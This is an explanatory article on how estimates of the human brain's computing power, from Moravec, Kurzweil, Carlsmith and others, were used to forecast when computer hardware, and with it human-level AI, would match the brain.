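# How comparisons between computers and the human brain shaped expectations about AI

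## What it means for a computer to match the brain

Since the 1970s, forecasters have predicted when machines would match human intelligence by comparing the speed of computers with estimates of how much computing the human brain does. These forecasts usually begin with a figure for brain-equivalent compute, the computing speed a machine would need to do what a human brain does. The forecaster then extends the trend in computer hardware until it reaches that speed. The date when a given class of machine reaches it is the date of hardware parity.

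The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. The comparison has since appeared in a US statute, government-funded brain research, company plans and the grant-making of a large foundation. Critics have long objected that fast hardware is useless without the right software, which may be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil accepted the point and answered it with further arguments. The hardware comparison has problems too. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by factors of thousands or more, and people can mean several quite different things when they say that a computer "matches the brain".

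### Neurons, synapses and units of speed

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that send and receive electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its branching ends. These ends connect to other neurons at synapses. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this voltage change is called the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, which is part of how the brain learns.

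An average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so a whole brain has something like 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

Researchers in this field usually measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Older writing, particularly Moravec's, uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any basic step of a processor, including steps that do no arithmetic, so MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2016) pointed out that comparisons of brain estimates mix such units freely, though he thought this might not matter much when the estimates are so rough. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, then 10¹⁵ FLOP/s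 is a billion MIPS.

### Counting synapses

Most published estimates of the brain's speed come from multiplying the number of synapses by the number of signals each one receives per second and by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one signal. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made this calculation in 1989, Kurzweil in 1999 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017.

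Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, worked through it in much more detail for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The foundation wanted to know when AI might be able to do what people do, and Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested some of the arguments that started the project. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, arrived at a low and a high figure:

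- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 signal per second × 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Neurons signal less often on average than many earlier estimators assumed. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, and several published estimates use an average near that. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, mainly because of the energy each spike uses. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged even 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated that they average 0.16.

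The simplest model needs one FLOP per signal, because when a spike arrives, the program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The figure of 100 is mostly a margin that allows for various models of learning and for an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who put the computation needed to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds at 40 FLOP.

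A program would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, depending on how realistic the model is. For about 10¹¹ neurons, that again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The match between the two ranges is weaker evidence because Carlsmith says he did not choose the high and low values independently.

The estimate depends heavily on how often synapses are updated. Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, and most synapses are silent at any given moment. Many brain modellers instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this requires at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. A still higher estimate follows from a 2020 study in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical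 neuron. Their network requires about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so simulating 10¹¹ neurons this way would require about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. In recordings, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables. A program might therefore be able to model the group without modelling each neuron. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing on the whole. He also warns against drawing confidence from the number of published estimates that fall in a similar range. Nearly all of them rest on the same multiplication, so they would share any flaw in that approach.

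### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith uses the term "mechanistic method" for modeling the brain's parts and adding up the computation required. He trusts this method most, and he checked it against three others.

In the functional method, researchers take a part of the brain whose task a computer can already do, measure how much computation the computer uses, and scale that up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith tried it with the visual cortex and an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 10⁹ FLOP to label one picture. People can recognise around ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep pace. Carlsmith then had to guess how to scale this up. In his middle case, he assumed that labelling pictures takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that a classifier as good as human vision would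 need 100 times more computation. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses give answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He says he made these inputs up. It is unclear whether the share of the brain "used for" labelling pictures is a real quantity, and he compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He takes the exercise as only weak evidence that the synapse-counting range is not much too low.

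The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg had calculated 1.6 × 10²² the same way, using a lower figure for the energy per bit. Treating this limit as a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replicate each step. Neither assumption follows from the physics, because a computer can in theory do long calculations while erasing almost nothing. Carlsmith still thinks the ceiling probably holds, because brain tissue is far less efficient than Landauer's principle allows. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit.

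The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, another adviser to the foundation, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, exceeds both figures. If the chip is better at communication, perhaps it is at least as good at computation, which would put the brain at or below the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts used a different measure of communication and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate and puts little weight on them.

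Joseph Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much, at under 10%. He spoke to more than 30 experts, but he did not choose them to be representative, and he suspects that his selection favoured people sympathetic to low figures. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

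### Why the brain has no FLOP count

An engineer can look up a chip's FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it can do per second, because other engineers designed its circuits to do that arithmetic. The brain wasn't designed to do such arithmetic, so an observer has to decide which physical events, such as ions flowing through channels or chemicals crossing the gaps between neurons, count as operations. Channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses, so counting channel events gives a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

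The effort a brain puts into a task is also a poor guide to what the task requires. A person who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses a great many neural spikes to do what a chip does in one FLOP. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person an hour and a computer microseconds.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with an analogy. If the only bridge across a river is made of steel, the question of how many bricks it is equivalent to has no answer as it stands. One can ask how many bricks would be *enough* to build a bridge there, and studying the steel bridge may help answer that, but it will not show the smallest number of bricks that would work. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s likewise estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, not the least that could match it. Most people who have quoted a figure for the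 brain's speed have not said which of these questions they were answering.

The unit is still in use. Sachin Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calculates how much machine computation a civilisation could power and expresses the result in human brains, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. That is ten times the speed Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Sharma gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ in one part of the paper and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. He says that the brain is a rough yardstick and that so many FLOP/s would not amount to a mind. He estimates that the world's machine-learning hardware in 2024 was equivalent to between 100,000 and 10 million brains. The range is wide partly because the brain's speed is uncertain and partly because nobody knows what share of data-centre computing goes to AI.

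Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities faced a related difficulty in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which estimates how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality might exist by 2050. One of his two approaches starts from the projected capacity of AI chips, so he has to assume how much computing each such system requires. He remarks that counting basic operations requires some sense of what the different numbers mean.

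### Four claims that people run together

Even if everyone agreed on a figure, the claim that a computer matches the brain could be about speed, simulation, number of parts or training. A machine can meet one of these standards while failing the others.

Speed is the simplest measure. In 2020 the world's fastest supercomputer, Fugaku in Japan, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's synapse-counting range. By that measure, a machine costing about $1 billion was already as fast as the brain. But a fast processor sits idle if the machine cannot store the data it needs or deliver it in time. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory required to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step.

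A brain simulation is a program that models neurons and their connections, whether or not it does anything intelligent. The computing power it needs depends on how detailed the model is. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of populations of neurons and 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows individual molecules. Enough computing power does not guarantee that the simulation will behave like the animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that acted like a real one across a wide range of situations. With so few neurons, computing speed can hardly have been the main obstacle. An AI system can also be useful without simulating a brain, and Sandberg expected AI built from scratch to work quite differently from the brain, perhaps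 with far less computation.

Component counts compare numbers of parts, such as transistors with neurons, or synapses with parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training. These comparisons are easy to make but hard to interpret. The V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it runs at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses this example as a warning about his own method, since counting synapses could go wrong in the same way. Neuron counts can mislead even within one brain. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its mass. Doctors have reported a few people who lack a cerebellum and whose intelligence seems only mildly affected, though other researchers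 dispute some of these cases.

The remaining claim is that training a machine took as much computation as a person's brain does during their upbringing. This claim concerns total computation, whereas hardware parity concerns speed.

### Running a mind and training one

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of running compute, the speed needed to operate a finished AI system. Developers of modern AI first have to produce the system by training it. During training, a program works through a vast number of examples and adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, so it is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s.

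Training a model can take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go by playing nearly five million games against itself.

A similar sum is possible for people. Someone aged about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then

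10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

is the computation that went into producing that adult, counting from birth. Now take a computer that runs at exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On this estimate it is fast enough to run a human-level mind in real time, if someone hands it the finished software. If it has to produce the software by training, and the training takes as much computation as a human upbringing, the computer will need 32 years. A single V100 would need more than 300. Fugaku could do it in about a month, assuming it kept up its full speed throughout, because it is 400 times faster than the machine that merely runs the mind. Developers can also spread training across many chips at once, which shortens the wait but leaves the total unchanged.

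How long the wait is depends heavily on which estimate of the brain one starts from:

| Assumed speed of the brain | Computation in 10⁹ seconds | Time on a machine as fast as Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 7 hours |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | about 80,000 years |

In the third row, Fugaku could run four such minds at once but would take eight years to train one. A forecaster who watches only for hardware parity could therefore expect human-level AI years before it is practical to train.

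The lifetime sum is a poor guide to how much computation training will take. It assumes that a machine learns from experience as efficiently as a child does, and there is no particular reason why it should. It also leaves out whatever evolution contributed by shaping the newborn's brain. But machines sometimes learn narrow skills quickly. Sandberg noted in 2016 that a network could learn to recognise objects in a week, months faster than a baby. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra later used his work and several such quantities, which she called biological anchors, to estimate how much computation training would take.

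Sharma estimates that the largest AI training runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 300 times the total computation it performs in a lifetime. If it runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the training run is three times the lifetime total. Carlsmith thinks a machine is very unlikely to need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain, and at that speed the lifetime total would be more than 3,000 times the training run.

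## Hans Moravec's estimates, 1974 to 2009

Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power because his robot was so slow. In the 1970s he was a graduate student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writing programs that used a television camera to steer a vehicle around obstacles. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, ran at just under 1 MIPS and took several minutes to process each picture, while the human eye handles about ten pictures a second.

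Over the next three decades, Moravec twice raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, and he changed his predictions of when computers would reach it more often. He described most of these changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His dates are easy to misread without the prices of the machines, because he expected expensive machines to reach the brain's speed long before cheap ones.

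| When he wrote | Operations per second needed | Machine | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer costing millions of dollars | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | The 2020s |
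| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | A personal computer | About 2028 to 2038 |

Moravec counted one instruction as one operation, so 10¹² operations per second is a million MIPS.

### A million PDP-10s

In 1974, Moravec estimated the number of switching operations in the brain and compared it with the number in computer circuits. By this estimate, AI laboratories needed computers about a million times faster than the ones they had. Intel was already making single-chip computers, and Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million of them within ten years.

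Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, derived the factor of a million in two ways. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated vision as processing ten pictures a second, of a million points each. He guessed that the visual cortex applies about a thousand simple operations to each picture, because it is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one. One such operation is subtracting the local average brightness to bring out detail. A thousand operations on each of ten pictures makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then reduced the shortfall for vision to a factor of 100,000, since a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

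His other derivation used information theory. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change once a millisecond. Together they could produce 4 × 10¹³ bits of information a second, compared with at most 10⁷ for a PDP-10. The ratio is about 4 million, which he called "about a million". This method gives a high figure for the brain, because neurons seldom fire.

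In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, cutting the cost to $1 million by 1986. He later recalled asking for billions, which is closer to what the machines would have cost at 1976 prices. He sold a popular version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), to the science fiction magazine *Analog*. In it he suggested that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded the project, and by the end of the 1970s he was talking about supercomputers twenty years away.

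### The retina estimate

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988). He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood fairly well what it does and he had spent years writing programs that did something similar. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes the method in full.

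Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there. The retina does this about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

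1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec's estimate equals 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts converted it to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of the range that Carlsmith later obtained by counting synapses.

An advantage of the method is that it does not require knowing how neurons work. When a reader objected that structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec replied that he had started from the retina's overall output, which already reflects any computation inside its cells. His reply holds as long as the retina only detects edges and movement.

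Moravec also assumed very efficient software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He said this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He instead had in mind programs that reproduce the overall effect of groups of about a thousand neurons.

The largest assumption is that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec's total in *Mind Children* was only 10¹³, because he scaled up by a factor of 10,000. He later recalled basing that factor on the number of neurons, though the counts in his 1998 paper (100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain) give a factor of only 1,000. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

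The journal that published the 1998 paper also ran *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which contained objections from readers, including the economist Robin Hanson (1998), and Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg thought the volumes of the retina and the brain were not comparable, because the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He estimated that the brain had only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be too small, but this looks like a slip, since a lower ratio gives a lower total, 1 million to 10 million MIPS. His own rough estimate, based on signals between groups of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS.

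Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get as much computing as possible from a given volume of tissue, whatever the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might still be unrepresentative. It has to be thin enough for light to pass through, which may have made it unusually compact and efficient, in which case his total is too high. But evolution may have found better designs elsewhere in the brain, where tissue doesn't have to be so thin, in which case his total is too low. Moravec's own 1974 estimate had counted signals, but he rejected Sandberg's count of them because he thought the final computation mattered, "not the fuss in doing it".

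These disagreements have a fairly small effect on the predicted dates. Moravec believed that computers were doubling in speed every year by the late 1990s. At that rate, his tenfold increase in the estimate delays the predicted date by a little over three years. Even the ten-thousandfold gap between Sandberg's lowest and highest figures makes a difference of only 13 years.

Moravec also checked his total against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain's power for chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency,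 and if Moravec had guessed a different one, the match would have fitted a brain ten times more or less powerful equally well.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec expected computers to match people within a few decades, and he argued that fifty years of AI research had achieved so little because researchers had spent most of that time on machines that never got faster. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold, but Moravec (1998) noted in *Power and Presence* that the money available for each AI machine fell just as fast. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. All of them ran at roughly 1 MIPS, which he considered equal to an insect. After 1990 the machines got faster instead of cheaper, reaching 500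 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec argued that the abilities of AI programs had grown in step with computer speed. At 1 MIPS a vision program could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good as ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and at 100 MIPS these programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Chess was useful evidence because computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines since 1960. Chess programs improved steadily through the decades when, on his account, the rest of AI was standing still.

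John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. He joked about how many geniuses AI would take, which Moravec remembered as two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

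McCarthy answered Moravec's 1976 essay within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

McCarthy also used Moravec's own arithmetic to argue against him. If seeing one picture takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 can finish in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he had a method for vision and lacked only speed, he could run it slowly on one picture and show the result. McCarthy said it was "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

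Moravec's *Analog* article partly explains why he might not yet have had a program worth running for two days. He could often judge a change to his program only after it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. Ideas that needed ten or a hundred times more computing would have taken days or weeks per trial, so he could not reasonably test them. Slow machines were therefore keeping researchers from finding the right program. Moravec compared this with aviation, where a weak engine requires a nearly perfect aircraft but "with enough power anything will fly". His explanation also implies that the right program was still missing.

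Neither man changed his mind. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec conceded that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough. He declined to give a date for human-level AI, because most researchers believed it needed fundamental new ideas and nobody could say when those would come. In 1987 he had given a range of 5 to 500 years. The two also interpreted Deep Blue differently. McCarthy thought that a chess machine doing many millions of times as much computation as a human player showed how little programmers understood about how people play.

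### Robin Hanson's objections

Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest machine that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show that its speed had also stayed at 1 MIPS. Hanson recalled that some laboratories had used a parallel supercomputer called the Connection Machine.

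In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of adapting a robot mapping program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated too slowly for him to get more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He argued that firing people and giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would make each of them a hundred times more powerful, a gain of about seven years, but that the political reaction would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own logic, the remaining laboratories would still be ahead after such a cut.

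Moravec then built a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, which they reach in year 20. If the funder fires seven-eighths of them and spends the savings on hardware, the remaining 125 could succeed in year 17. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough power by year 14, but Moravec didn't believe ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model also needed to include the number of trials required and how the rate of successful trials depends on people and machines. He added that if any number of people could work on the problem at once without interfering with each other, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions once the hardware became cheap.

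He also objected to Moravec's evidence. Programs for chess, vision, speech and handwriting had improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing speed was the obstacle there. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's limited knowledge, so progress in the fields they avoided is weak evidence about the problems they chose.

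Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by studying only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly. He called computing power the "pacing factor" under current conditions, accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous machines, and said that larger systems would need much more data gathering. One of his own examples, the Carnegie Mellon University speech recogniser Sphinx II, supports Hanson. It had about 100 MIPS of special circuitry, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

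### Twenty or thirty more years

In the 1998 paper, Moravec expected a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to pass 100 million MIPS within about a decade. He did not expect this to produce human-level AI, because nobody would use such an expensive machine to do one person's work. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. To estimate when that would happen, he plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, a kind of curve Kurzweil also used, and arrived at the 2020s.

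Grace thought the $1,000 threshold was far too low. A $1,000 computer that worked forty hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, and a machine that could replace a person would be worth hundreds of times as much. She expected someone to build one by the time the hardware cost $1 million, which would make the date a little over a decade earlier. In 1998, another reader had asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec said it would take hundreds of millions and that people with money saw no sign it would pay off. He was content to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

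Ten years later, Moravec forecast a later date in *Rise of the Robots*, a Scientific American article published in 2008 and put online in 2009. He compared the weights of the retina and the brain instead of their volumes. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing layer, which weighs 0.02 grams, and from this ratio he got the same rounded estimate of 100 million MIPS. Personal computers had reached 10,000 MIPS, and he thought the remaining ten-thousandfold gap would close in 20 or 30 years. Around 1999, when the gap was a millionfold, he had also predicted that it would close in two or three decades.

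Grace took the change to mean that Moravec thought hardware prices were falling more slowly, but she knew of no evidence that they were. Moravec's figures imply a slightly earlier date. Robot researchers' computers had gone from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 10,000 MIPS in 2008, and at that pace they would have become another 10,000 times faster by 2026.

Moravec wrote in the same article that if computers became powerful enough to match the whole brain and still could not reproduce some human or animal skill, this would be evidence against his view. It would mean that brains have some ability that computers lack, and scientists would have to identify it.

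### What he predicted for 2010

Moravec now has a reputation for predicting human-level AI by 2010. A 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the archive index *Hans Moravec*, attributes that forecast to him. The passage in *Mind Children*, however, is about hardware. Moravec wrote that if "this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century", the necessary 10¹³ operations per second would be "available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010". He expected the same speed "in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030". By his account, Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers costing about $6 million.

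The book gives later dates for machines as capable as people. It describes robots that would work alongside people in half a century, or around 2038, with far better reasoning than a human's and about equal senses and movement. In the preface to his next book, *Robot*, Moravec (1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*) summarised the *Mind Children* forecast as humanlike performance in personal computers in forty years, though he gave their price as $10,000. In a 1995 prediction collected by Elon University, he said that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

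Moravec expected AI to advance on the cheap machines that researchers could get, not on supercomputers. The year 2010 still came, understandably, to stand for his whole forecast, because if computing power is what holds AI back, a supercomputer as fast as the brain should be enough for at least one humanlike program.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to make robots with a reptile's senses and movement possible within a decade. In 1998 he moved the date to 2010. In 2008 he still expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots, with minds like a lizard's in many respects, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish.

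## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and their press coverage

Ray Kurzweil brought the comparison between computers and the brain to a mass audience. He had built an electronic keyboard, speech-recognition software and a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. He first charted the falling price of computing to decide which inventions were worth working on, and later used the chart to make forecasts about AI.

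Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. His standard is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test.

### The figures in three books

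Kurzweil (1999), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, estimated the brain's speed by counting the connections between neurons:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Kurzweil called this "conservatively high". His figure of 200 a second is far above the 0.1 to 1 signals a second that Carlsmith later used, but Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations for each signal, and Kurzweil's total falls within Carlsmith's range.

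Kurzweil estimated when hardware would match the brain by starting from 1997, when $2,000 of specialised neural-network chips could do 2 billion calculations a second. If that speed doubled every year, 23 doublings would bring it to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020. He then gave the computer's price as $1,000, although his calculation was for $2,000, a difference that shifts the date by one year. Ordinary personal computers do this kind of work less efficiently, so he did not expect a $1,000 one to match the brain until 2025. The price also varies within the book. A sceptical blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), quotes a passage in which the machine that equals the brain in 2019 costs $4,000.

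Six years later his estimate was almost the same, but he reached it differently. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, scaled up from three small parts of the nervous system that researchers had already imitated in software:

- Moravec's figure for the retina, scaled up by weight, gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second.
- Lloyd Watts, who modelled hearing, needed about 10¹¹ a second to locate a sound as well as people do. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
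- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ a second, or 10,000 for each neuron. For the whole brain that is 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil took the agreement among these results as support for them, and used 10¹⁶ to be conservative. But all three have the same weakness as Moravec's method, because the part of the brain that researchers imitated may not be typical of the whole.

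Kurzweil also repeated his 1999 count of connections, which gave about 10¹⁶ events a second. He now allowed 1,000 calculations for each event, or 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He thought only a copy of a particular person's mind would need that much computation. If human-level AI needs it too, his estimate for human-level AI is a thousand times too low. He calculated that an error of this size would delay his forecasts by only about eight years, because he expected computing to improve rapidly.

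| | 1999 book | 2005 book |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain, in calculations a second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| A supercomputer reaches it | About 2010 | Early 2010s |
| $1,000 of computing reaches it | About 2020 | About 2020 |
| An ordinary $1,000 computer reaches it | 2025 | 2025 |
| Memory of the brain | 10¹⁵ bits | 10¹³ bits |
| $1,000 buys that much memory | 2023 | About 2018 |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | 2029 |

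Kurzweil's memory estimate fell a hundredfold because he stopped counting synapses. In 2005 he assumed that an expert knows roughly 100,000 "chunks" of information, such as the positions a chess master recognises, and that these make up 1% of the expert's knowledge. At a million bits per chunk, the total is 10¹³ bits.

In 2005 Kurzweil's chart again showed an ordinary $1,000 computer reaching the brain's speed in 2025. He moved the date up to 2020 by assuming that people would use chips designed for the task, which he thought could give a thousand times more computing for the money, or would borrow idle capacity from other computers on the internet.

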